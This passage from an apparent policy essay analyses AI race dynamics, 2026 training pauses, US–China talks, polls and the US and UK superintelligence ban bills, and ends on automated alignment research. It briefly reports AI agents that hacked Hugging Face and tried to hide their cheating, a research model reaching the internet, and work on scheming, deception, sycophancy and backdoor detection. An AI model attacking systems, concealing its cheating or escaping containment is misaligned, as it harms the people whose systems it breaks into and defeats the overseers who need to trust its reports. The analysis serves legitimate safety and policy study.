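On these numbers, both sides prefer a joint stop to a joint race once p is above about 1%. Between 1% and 5.5% they are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing regardless of what the other does, though both would be better off if both stopped. Above 5.5% they are in a stag hunt, in which each side does best by doing what the other does. Carlsmith thinks people too readily assume the prisoner's dilemma. In his example, the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its competitor does, and 10% if neither rushes. Rushing makes sense if the competitor rushes, but if the competitor holds back,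 it adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk. He warns that if each side announces that the other will obviously cheat, the prediction can become self-fulfilling.

Stopping can be the best choice even if the rival continues, provided that a second racer makes disaster more likely. With p at 10%, stopping is better when joining the race would add more than about 4.3 percentage points to the risk. But a government that trusts its own engineers more than its rival's may believe that joining would lower the risk.

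Disagreement about p is harder to overcome than distrust. If one side puts the chance of disaster at 20% and the other at 2%, the second will go on even if it is certain the first will stop. The first can work this out, so it goes on too. Friendlier relations don't help much. If they raised the value of a joint stop from 4 to 6, the threshold would fall only to 3.6%, and the second side would still go on. Disagreement about C has a similar effect, because a side that expects a disaster to mean a loss of 20 rather than 100 will not stop unless it puts p above 20%. Carlsmith likewise notes that a party that doesn't believe in the danger may rush whatever others do, and may not even want an agreement.

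*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model of AI races. Each team chooses how much safety to sacrifice for speed, but cannot choose to stop, so the thresholds above do not come from this model. A team's score is its capability minus its level of safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with a probability equal to the safety the team gave up. "Enmity" measures how bad a team thinks a rival's success would be, from 0 (no worse than its own) to 1 (as bad as a disaster).

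Suppose capability and safety matter about equally to the score, and no team knows how capable anyone is. At full enmity, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Halving the enmity reduces the chance to zero for two teams but only to 60% for five. Surprisingly, if two teams at full enmity learn each other's capabilities, the risk rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader that knows a rival is close behind cuts more corners. This is a reason for inspectors to report whether a country is obeying a limit without revealing how close it is to breaking it.

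### What each side would give up

A human-level ceiling would cost companies less than a ban on AI, because they could go on selling the models they have. Reuters reported in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) that Anthropic's sales had reached that annual rate by the end of July. But investors also pay for growth. OpenAI is planning a share listing and, according to Reuters in *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports* (2026), has sought funding at well above its March valuation of $852 billion. Under a ceiling, companies could still grow by selling more human-level labour, possibly a great deal of it, but they could not promise investors a better model next year. Rivals could also catch up with the leading company while it waited at the limit.

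The benefits of going further would go mostly to the company that got there, while most of the harm from a disaster would fall on other people. If the world would lose 100 in a disaster but the owners can lose only the 10 their company is worth, the risk at which they would stop rises from 5.5% to 30%. This applies to disasters that leave the owners alive but poorer. They would lose everything in an extinction too, so a company's leaders have a selfish reason to avoid one if they believe it could happen.

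Governments have a different motive, the fear of being weaker than a rival. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said in November 2026 that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That week, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. Bessent said China had ordered few of the second-tier Nvidia chips it may still buy because it was trying to build its own. He guessed that China was many years behind.

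A lead that long would let the United States stop for a while without being overtaken, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". But the policy that preserves the lead also gives China a reason to suspect that an American proposal to stop is meant to keep China in second place. The policy also gives China more reason to develop its own chip supply, which would later weaken one of the main ways to enforce a ceiling.

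China is publicly more supportive of international rules. Xi Jinping told Trump that the two countries should ensure AI "remains under human control", according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that he also urged countries to use open-source AI and offered to help developing countries build up their own. Promoting open-source AI would be hard to combine with a ceiling on capability, since developers can't take back a model once they publish it. A country that is behind also gives up less by endorsing restraint, so Xi's statements are weak evidence of what China would do if it led.

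### What companies gave up in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported the change, under which the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, distinguishes burning a lead from "dropping out of the race", which means stopping even though others will pull ahead. The old policy could have required Anthropic to drop out, but under the new one it would stop only if it had a lead to burn. The model predicts this behavior from a company that takes the danger seriously but expects its rivals to go on.

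The companies did pause some training for their own reasons. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed that the company had paused training on the models involved. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* records that he also said developers might have to "pace" AI to give society time to prepare. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models it intended to release. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

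OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model gained limited internet access. This time it stopped both reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. It restarted them on 1 October after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI used teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its secured systems and repaired the flaws they found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found further weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

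These pauses show that a leading company can stop training on short notice and still recover, but they are weak evidence that it would stop at a ceiling. Eleven days is only about 6% of the six months that Scher and colleagues think a Chinese company would need to catch up. OpenAI also set its own conditions for restarting and did not need to trust a rival. The pause served its commercial interest too, since a company whose agents break into other people's computers may lose customers. It would be much harder for a company to stop for years while its systems seem to work well.

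By September, several company leaders wanted to slow down together. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry and cooperation between countries. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators make a company easier to check but do not slow it down. Industry coordination would slow it down, but that depended on other companies. The model predicts this, because a company loses little by letting evaluators in alone but could lose its position by slowing down alone.

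The White House accord that Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September did not provide that coordination. The companies agreed to internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by a board committee, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and gives the companies no assurance that a competitor will slow down if they do. An auditor could also confirm that a company had followed its own rules while it trained a model well above human level.

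### The US–China dialogue

During Xi's visit to Washington in September, the two governments also agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) describe a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. The governments use different names for the technology, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence", but both promised another exchange by the end of November.

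On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He also said the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Nine days later, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent counted this among the trip's main achievements and said competition between the countries would not affect it. But at the Asia-Pacific summit there, Trump said the United States would oppose "any form of globalist regulation" that might control or stifle the technology. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes the disputes over chips and export controls as unresolved. The two leaders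 planned to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

Neither government has given up any training, chips or research, even temporarily. The promise about military decisions is the closest either has come to a limit, and each has its own reasons to keep it, since few leaders want a machine to start a war. A ceiling, by contrast, would require both to give up something they want. The incident channel is still useful because a government that hears about an accident directly is less likely to mistake it for an attack, and officials who have handled small incidents together may find it easier to negotiate something larger. Shared testing methods could also narrow disagreement about p, and an agreement depends more on that than on good relations between the leaders.

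### Costs and failures of restraint

Holding back also has drawbacks, which Carlsmith discusses openly even though he favours restraint. Even a perfectly run pause exposes people to the world's ordinary risks for longer, including some that safe superintelligence might remove. He uses a yearly risk of death of 0.75% for an individual, and a yearly risk of 0.1% that something other than AI permanently ruins civilisation. On these figures, another year of delay is worth it if it reduces the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on whose interests count. He thinks the early years of a pause would easily achieve that, but later ones might not. Demanding near-certainty before lifting the ceiling could therefore do harm.

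He worries more about badly run pauses. Within one country, a regulator can examine a company's safety case without building AI, much as an aviation authority certifies aircraft without making them. Rival countries have no such neutral regulator. If an American company had to show its methods to an international body with Chinese staff, the US government would assume that the Chinese government would learn them, and secret projects could use them to catch up. The leading country therefore gains less from a joint stop than the follower does. If its B falls from 4 to 2, its threshold rises from 5.5% to 7.3%.

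The rivals could solve this by merging their projects, but Carlsmith fears that a single project would concentrate power dangerously, as would a country that used AI to gain military supremacy and then imposed restraint on everyone else. He also takes seriously the possibility that democracies would lose ground to authoritarian states that restrained themselves less. He thinks advocates of AI safety have been too unwilling to admit this trade-off. He grants that an unrestrained race could also concentrate power, and that a slower race would give countries more time to build checks on that power.

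Rivals may also stop one part of the race and continue another. Carlsmith points out that if countries can verify limits on chips but not on research into algorithms, each may continue that research in secret because it expects the other to. Both would then obey the chip limits while preparing to break out of the agreement.

In a conversation published in *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, antra, a contributor to the research group Anima Labs, raises a harsher objection. Antra argues that weapons of mass destruction are of little use until an enemy knows about them, but a secret AI system benefits its owner every day. The reward for cheating is therefore very large, and antra doubts that any rule against training could go unbroken for more than three or four years. Antra also expects politics to make a pause almost impossible to lift. If governments foresee that, they have less reason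 to join one.

The conversation was informal, and antra gives no evidence for the figure of three or four years. Carlsmith is more hopeful and thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident of holding for at least a few years, possibly longer. The point about secret use is a good one, especially for a human-level ceiling, because the permitted AI could help people cheat, as Dickens warned. The fear that nobody could lift a pause is the opposite of the fear that someone will soon break it, but both could deter a careful government, which might expect to stay bound while a less scrupulous rival went ahead.

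### What could change the payoffs

Verified reciprocity is the most direct remedy for fear, because it raises each side's confidence that the other has stopped. It can also restrain people who do not believe in the danger. If inspectors catch 80% of violations in time to deprive the violator of any gain, continuing alone at p = 2% is worth 1.56 instead of 7.8, which is less than the 4 from stopping. On the same numbers, a detection rate above 60% would deter even a country that saw no danger from breaking an agreement. But inspection would not persuade that country to sign one, because it values an open race at 5, more than the 4 from stopping.

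If liability made a company's owners bear the full cost of 100 in the earlier example, their threshold would fall from 30% to 5.5%. But courts could not collect that much from a company worth 10, and after the worst disasters there might be no courts. Governments would have to impose the cost in advance, for example by requiring insurance against large accidents. Carlsmith suggests a stronger rule that would make it illegal to go further until a neutral third party certifies that the developer has met clear safety standards. The third party's estimate of p would then replace the company's. This would work best between companies in one country, and Carlsmith is more hopeful about such domestic rules than about international ones.

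Sharing the benefits of human-level AI would make a stop worth more. If B rose from 4 to 8, the threshold would fall to 1.8%, low enough that the side that puts the danger at 2% would keep to the stop. A government could offer access to medical discoveries, computing power or a share of the profits. Carlsmith describes an earlier proposal by Amodei, from 2024, that combines this offer with a threat. A coalition of democracies would use its advantage in chips and AI to seek military superiority, while offering a share of the benefits to countries that supported its strategy. The offer makes joining more attractive, but the bid for superiority might frighten China into racing harder instead of accepting.

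Unlike the other measures, a visible disaster could directly change both sides' beliefs about p at once. The Hugging Face attack changed beliefs within the industry to some extent, since OpenAI paused and its chief executive began to talk about pacing. But people drew different lessons from it. One commentator quoted in *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* thought such break-ins showed what a human attacker could do with the models, and were little evidence of the models' own goals. The Straits Times reported that Trump was still reluctant in September to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. A disaster might also make rivals more hostile. If a Chinese model caused serious damage in the United States, the US government could decide that AI was too dangerous to keep developing, or that it was too dangerous to let China lead.

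## Public support and the bills to ban superintelligence

The prospect of losing votes can also reduce a government's incentive to race ahead on AI, even if it doubts the danger. Many American and British voters say they want AI developed more slowly or more safely, and in September 2026 legislators in both countries put forward bills to ban superintelligence. Neither bill would hold AI at roughly human level while researchers use it to study alignment, and both might forbid much of that research.

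### What the polls measure

Two of the polls come from groups that campaign for a ban. ControlAI, which later wrote the British bill, commissioned one from YouGov. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, published the other shortly before it released a public statement against superintelligence. Gallup and the Pew Research Center, which also ran polls, were not campaigning for a ban. Gallup worked with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants the United States to stay ahead in technology.

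| Poll | Date and sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov for ControlAI | January 2025, 2,344 British adults | Should the law ban the development of smarter-than-human AI? | 60% in favour |
| Gallup with the think tank | April–May 2025, 3,128 US adults | Keep rules on safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or go as fast as possible with fewer rules? | 80% for rules, 9% for speed |
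| Pew | June 2025, 5,023 US adults | Does the growing use of AI in daily life make you more concerned or more excited? | 50% more concerned, 10% more excited |
| Future of Life Institute | September–October 2025, 2,000 US adults | When, if ever, should anyone develop superhuman AI? | 64% not until proven safe, or never |

Safety conditions are more popular than bans. In the YouGov poll, 87% of respondents backed a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release, while 60% backed the ban. The Future of Life Institute's 64% figure combines people who would accept superhuman AI once it was proved safe with people who would never accept it. Only the first group shares the aim of a human-level ceiling, which is to go beyond human level eventually.

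Mentioning a drawback does not seem to reduce public support much. Gallup told respondents that rules might slow AI down, and four in five still chose them. In an Axios Harris poll from May 2025, 77% wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs. But "slower" and "delayed" understate a stop that could last ten years. Gallup's question also covered data security, so people who care mainly about privacy could have given the same answer as people who fear extinction.

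None of the questions in the table mentions China. Donald Trump tells voters they must choose between racing and losing to China, and a respondent who believes him might want strict rules at home only if China accepted them too. A better poll would ask half its sample about a ban with a treaty and the other half about a ban without one. It would also ask whether AI should stop at human level, because someone who wants a ban on superintelligence may equally oppose millions of human-level systems competing for jobs.

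More recent figures are consistent with this. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours Podcast, reports in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. He also says that four in five, including almost 80% of Republicans, want to keep safety rules even if that slows development. That matches what Gallup found more than a year before the attack on Hugging Face, so it isn't evidence that the attack changed anyone's mind.

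People can hold an opinion like this without basing their vote on it. Wiblin thinks AI was not among the top three issues in the November 2026 midterm elections, though it was perhaps the fourth or fifth biggest driver of the backlash against the Republicans. When voters could decide on AI directly, the question was usually about data centres. Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* cites a count of roughly 45 local ballot measures, including about 33 restrictive ones that passed. The main complaints were electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. Local limits on data centres might slow the growth of computing power a little, but votes for them don't show what people think about superintelligence.

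### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. The statement describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, and calls for a prohibition on developing it until conditions on safety and public support are met. Signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, who advised Barack Obama on national security, also signed it.

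The statement is short, which helps explain how such different people could agree on it. It sets the limit far above the level of a skilled professional, so people who want to stop at human level and people who want to stop today can both sign it. A signature is good evidence that a person rejects an unrestricted race to superintelligence, but it gives little indication of which alternative they prefer.

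The Pro-Human AI Declaration of 2026 repeats the call for a conditional prohibition and adds demands about concentrated power, legal liability and the effects of AI on people's lives. It also demands off-switches for powerful systems and opposes designs that let AI replicate itself, improve itself autonomously or resist shutdown. The rule on self-improvement could affect a human-level ceiling more than the prohibition does, because a system able to do alignment research could probably also help to improve itself.

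### The American bill

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it three weeks later. The definition of superintelligence changed between the announcement and the introduction. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary published first, covered systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That definition would have banned human-level AI outright, including the AI workforce that a human-level ceiling is meant to provide.

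The press release of 23 September, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, instead describes the bill as covering AI that "exceeds" human performance across most domains. This test would not cover a system that only matched people, but it would probably cover Plan A's systems, which match or beat the top experts. A second test covers any system able to destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. It might cover human-level systems if enough of them worked together.

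The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. The Hong Kong news site HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* also lists evading shutdown commands, carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better versions of itself.

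Read literally, this list covers systems below human level and may already include some frontier models. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face carried out an unauthorised cyberattack and, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, tried to hide their cheating. Developers might be able to keep such models by removing the listed abilities under the new agency's supervision, but nobody yet knows how to remove them reliably.

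The list could also hinder alignment research in two ways. Unless the rules made an exception, a ban on developing any system with the capacity to deceive would forbid researchers to build deceptive models as test cases. OpenAI's Superalignment team planned to build similar models. Casar also said the bill would halt the capacity "for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". An automated alignment researcher that works out how to train a safer successor has this capacity.

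#### The pause

The bill would pause the development of advanced AI while the government set up a new Department of Artificial Intelligence. The House version, described in The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, covers systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, and the head of the department would adjust this threshold every year. The threshold is ten times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. If the computation needed for a given ability kept falling by a factor of three each year, the threshold would have to drop to about 10^24 within two years to cover equally capable models.

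During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, and companies could not deploy unreleased ones. Fine-tuning is a basic tool for alignment researchers, who use it to change a model's behaviour, to build the deceptive models just mentioned, and to check whether a model is hiding an ability. Researchers could still study how existing frontier models behave and experiment on smaller models, but they could not train the most capable models with a new alignment method to test whether it works.

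The pause would last until the department is fully staffed and has issued the required safety rules. The president would appoint the department's secretary, normally with the Senate's approval, so either could prolong the pause by delaying the appointment. A president could also shorten it by rushing out weak rules. After the pause, companies would have to submit plans before developing an advanced system and get final approval before releasing it to the public.

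The ban would be permanent. Its sponsors have not proposed a test for lifting it, so Congress would have to pass another law to end it even if researchers solved alignment. The Statement on Superintelligence is closer to the aim of holding AI at roughly human level while alignment is studied, because it leaves open a way to develop more capable AI later.

#### Penalties and supporters

Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Sanders and Casar compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as a legal action to dissolve the company, cancel its charter and end its business for good. HK01 reports that employees who do not make the decisions could be banned from the industry for ten years.

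These penalties could deter executives whom a fine would not, because executives may fear prison even when a gamble looks good for shareholders. But very harsh penalties also give people a reason to hide accidents. Someone who discovers that a model has unexpectedly gained a forbidden ability should report it at once, but may not if the report could end the company.

Some employees of AI companies support the bill. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks superintelligence could go very well or very badly and does not want anyone to take that gamble. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind who spoke only for himself, considers existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the present course. The Alliance for Secure AI, which also wants an enforceable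 deal with China, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but did not endorse the ban. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, asked for a "more measured approach".

### The British bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September 2026. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* quotes the bill's definition, which covers AI that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities. The definition makes no comparison with human ability. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the campaign's own draft, uses almost the same words and lists the authorities as the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. The draft still has some wrong cross-references,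 and its clauses may differ in detail from those of the bill before Parliament.

A ban that defines superintelligence by its danger to the state doesn't have to specify which human to compare a system with. It would cover a narrow system that could disable the police and the army, but not a brilliant one that couldn't threaten the government. The danger would be hard to prove because testers can't let a system try to overthrow the government, so a court would have to infer it from lesser abilities.

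The draft therefore lists four "precursor skills" that the Home Secretary would have to regulate:

- breaking into computer systems
- manipulating people into serious harm
- acquiring money and other financial resources
- developing dangerous technology, such as biological weapons or armed robots

An ability counts only if the AI can use it without meaningful human direction. The draft does not define what level of an ability is too high. It treats work designed to produce a "material improvement" in any of the four abilities as helping to develop superintelligence, and an improvement is material if an expert would call it a meaningful increase. If Parliament passed the draft, it would freeze the four abilities near their levels at the time, whereas a human-level ceiling would let them rise to a chosen limit.

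Developers would also have to filter their training data, avoid rewarding the forbidden skills, and manage other abilities that might carry over into those skills. General programming skill probably carries over into hacking, so this last requirement could restrict some of the most useful AI research assistants.

#### Would it catch automated alignment research?

Section 14 of ControlAI's draft would make it a crime to intentionally pursue a "precursor accelerant", a category in which the Home Secretary would have to include automated AI research and development. The draft defines this as enabling AI systems to carry out AI research to a substantial extent while acting with "material autonomy". Examples include generating hypotheses, designing experiments and evaluation methods, training and testing AI systems, and modifying their feedback and reward mechanisms.

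Much of alignment research consists of these activities, and the ban has no exemption for safety research. Someone accused of intentionally developing superintelligence, or helping others to, could not escape conviction by showing that the work was meant to bring benefits or that it followed a voluntary safety code. The ban also binds the Crown, so a government laboratory would have no general exemption.

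Whether an AI's work would be legal depends on who approves it. An AI has material autonomy if it determines or materially influences the work's objectives, agenda, designs or methods, and no person has specified or approved them before each material stage. If an AI proposed an experiment to detect scheming and a researcher approved the design before the AI ran it, the work would probably be legal. It would probably be illegal if the AI chose the question, ran the experiment and used the results to plan the next one without a researcher's approval.

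So the offence would allow AI assistants but prohibit most of what people mean by automated alignment research, including the alignment MVP that Carlsmith hopes for. A large AI workforce would need many human reviewers. If 10,000 copies each reached a new stage once a day, and one person could properly review 20 designs a day, the project would need 500 reviewers.

A company might try to get around the draft's rule on research by approving everything without reading it. The draft's definition of the precursor skills discounts "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement, but the rule on research does not repeat those words. A court could decide that approval has to be genuine, but Parliament should say so in the law. Parliament could also write an exception for supervised alignment work in secure facilities, as a human-level ceiling would require, but companies might then describe ordinary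 capabilities research as safety work.

The penalty for automating AI research is the same as for building a superintelligence. An individual could get life imprisonment. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, with further daily fines if the offence continued. The court would normally have to order the model destroyed. Unlike the summary of the American bill, the British draft includes a scheme to encourage people to report accidents and unintended results without fear of prosecution.

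### The case against a ban

Trump's main objection is that the United States would lose a race it is winning. According to Roll Call, he said at the United Nations in September that whoever wins superintelligence "wins". Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes his promise to encourage the technology, "not rein it in". It also notes that he seemed to use "superintelligence" to mean AI in general, so his remarks may not reflect a considered view about systems far beyond human ability.

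The slogan has a serious argument behind it. The American pause would start without a treaty and could last longer than the six months that Scher and colleagues think a Chinese company would need to catch up. If it did, the United States would give up its lead, and perhaps its best bargaining chip, before China had promised anything. Casar acknowledged that people in the technology industry oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement, but replied that no other industry sets its own rules according to its own tolerance for risk. That is a good argument for regulation, but it doesn't address the concern about China. Congress could address that concern better by making the longer part of the pause depend on verified restraint abroad.

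The administration also objects to mandatory licences. According to The Standard, Executive Order 14409 rules them out for new models and rejects what it calls overly burdensome regulation, though it includes measures against national security risks. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that the administration relies instead on a voluntary process, which Trump created by executive order in June, for developers to share frontier models with the government before release. Supporters can say that this process gives officials early knowledge of dangerous models without making companies wait for permission, but it works only for companies that choose to take part.

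Conservative critics doubt that anyone could enforce a worldwide ban. RedState's *Dirty Little Secret Comes Out About Bernie Sander's 'Doomer' Push* (2026) points out that the Senate has no authority over other countries. It also objects that ControlAI, a British campaign group funded by the investor Jaan Tallinn, helped with the American bill. ControlAI advised on that bill and wrote the British one. Voters are entitled to know about the group's role, but it does not make either bill better or worse. The two sides agree about enforcement more than they seem to. Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi* reports that ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, told reporters that a national law does not stop someone from building superintelligence elsewhere and that only international agreements can. Both bills would require their governments to seek such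 an agreement.

Another objection is that talk of extinction makes AI companies look more powerful than they are and distracts from the harm AI does now. People who hold this view may still want strict rules, but on jobs, fraud or electricity use. Industry leaders who take the risk of extinction seriously have mostly asked for testing, outside evaluators and a slower pace, which would let them continue developing AI.

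The British government refused to back Sobel's bill on the day he introduced it. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government did not consider a ban the "right approach" but was exploring narrower measures against national security risks. A week later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill, and the government refused again (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). A British ban would also have a limited effect by itself, because ControlAI's draft does not cover work done wholly abroad, so a company could move its research to another country.

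### After the midterms

Both bills were unlikely to pass when they were introduced. The American one's chances have since improved, but it is still unlikely to pass. Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, and the next day Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat who helped introduce the House version, called for a pause and a ban to top the party's agenda from "day 1". The Senate and House versions, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, are in committee. They will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

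Wiblin counts at least 250 Democratic seats in the new House and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster, so a united Democratic Party would need four Republican senators. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin names three Republican senators who have led calls for action on AI, Josh Hawley, John Kennedy and Marsha Blackburn, and suspects others quietly agree. He thinks a strong bill on AI could get 60 votes but would have great trouble surviving a veto.

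Not every Democrat wants a ban. Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler have proposed the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have a federal standards agency publish voluntary guidelines on deploying AI agents, according to Common Dreams. The AI Kill Switch Act, also bipartisan, would require companies to remain able to shut down their increasingly autonomous systems.

Wiblin expects more from measures that could win large majorities in both parties. Congress could make companies protect their models from theft, strengthen controls on chip exports to China and act against smuggling. It might also protect whistleblowers and require companies to report incidents. A human-level ceiling would need nearly all of these measures, though none of them would limit how capable AI may become. Congress could pass them before anyone agreed where the ceiling should be.

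In Britain, Parliament scheduled the first full debate on Sobel's bill, its second reading, for 13 November. The bill is unlikely to get much further without government support, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, because bills from individual MPs rarely become law. The government had also rejected a proposed power to switch off dangerous AI systems in an emergency. TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* attributes the proposal to the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones.

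Burnham has since voiced more concern in public. He told a committee of MPs that AI was approaching a "tipping point" and might come to develop itself with little human involvement, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*. He wants G20 leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" in November 2027. It would keep people in control of AI systems, make developers report risks and incidents, let independent experts assess companies, and direct the benefits to the public. He has not proposed a limit on capability. The compact would come a year after the speech, and OpenAI and Anthropic each released several new models in 2026 alone.

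## What human-level systems can contribute to alignment research

AI systems are already good at some alignment research, so a law that forbade automating it would sacrifice useful work. In 2026, AI agents found ways to reduce known faults in other models and handled the engineering for open-ended research projects. But experts who graded their answers to open research questions rejected them. So far, AI agents have done best where a person or a piece of software can reliably tell a good result from a bad one.

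### How researchers check a result

Carlsmith sorts alignment research by how people check it. A reliable check lets developers train a system on a task and notice when the system does it badly. He is most hopeful about research that people can check by experiment. For example, a researcher can train a model to pursue a hidden goal, give the model to auditors who don't know the goal, and count how often their method finds the goal. The researcher planted the goal, so there is a right answer. Experiments like this run at computer speed and often need much less computation than experiments on making AI more capable. Researchers can also look inside a model and alter it, which neuroscientists can seldom do with a brain.

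Mathematical proof is a surer check, but fewer alignment questions allow it. Some researchers have tried to define exactly when a defender can detect a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. Given such a definition, an AI system could search for a proof, and proof-checking software could verify every step, which would be necessary because AI systems have produced convincing but false proofs. However, no software can determine whether the definition is a good one, and a valid proof based on a poor definition gives no protection. Carlsmith considers formal methods less central to alignment than experiments.

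On other questions, experts can only think and argue. Suppose researchers deliberately train a small model to scheme, and a new test detects the scheming. They must then judge how much they can infer about a large model trained in the ordinary way. Carlsmith calls such work conceptual research and compares it to philosophy and forecasting, where people have often long disagreed without settling the matter. He worries most about automating this kind of research, because human judgement alone is a weak check on it. But he says it is not yet clear that conceptual research will be much harder to automate in practice, and in 2025 he already found frontier models decent at philosophy.

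Real projects mix these kinds of work. An agent running an experiment also chooses which behaviour to look for and how to describe what it sees. Bowkis and colleagues point out that such choices need judgement even when the task looks mechanical.

### Ten known faults

The most detailed evidence on easily checked work comes from Anthropic. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set AI agents to work on ten faults in small open models. The faults included deception, obeying prompts designed to get around safety training, and sycophancy, in which a model gives up a true answer because the user believes something else.

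For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and used it to train the model for about 30 minutes. A separate program scored the model on three to five tests of the fault. Each score measured the share of the gap the method had closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores, so a method had to improve the model on every test. Chen and colleagues threw out methods that clearly harmed the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

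The agents reduced all ten faults. Their top methods also improved results on a test the agents never saw, and the methods chosen for further study still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The treated models also behaved better on almost every fault in longer simulated conversations, which played no part in choosing the methods. The gains depended on having several good tests, because when agents worked towards a single test, the improvement did not carry over to others.

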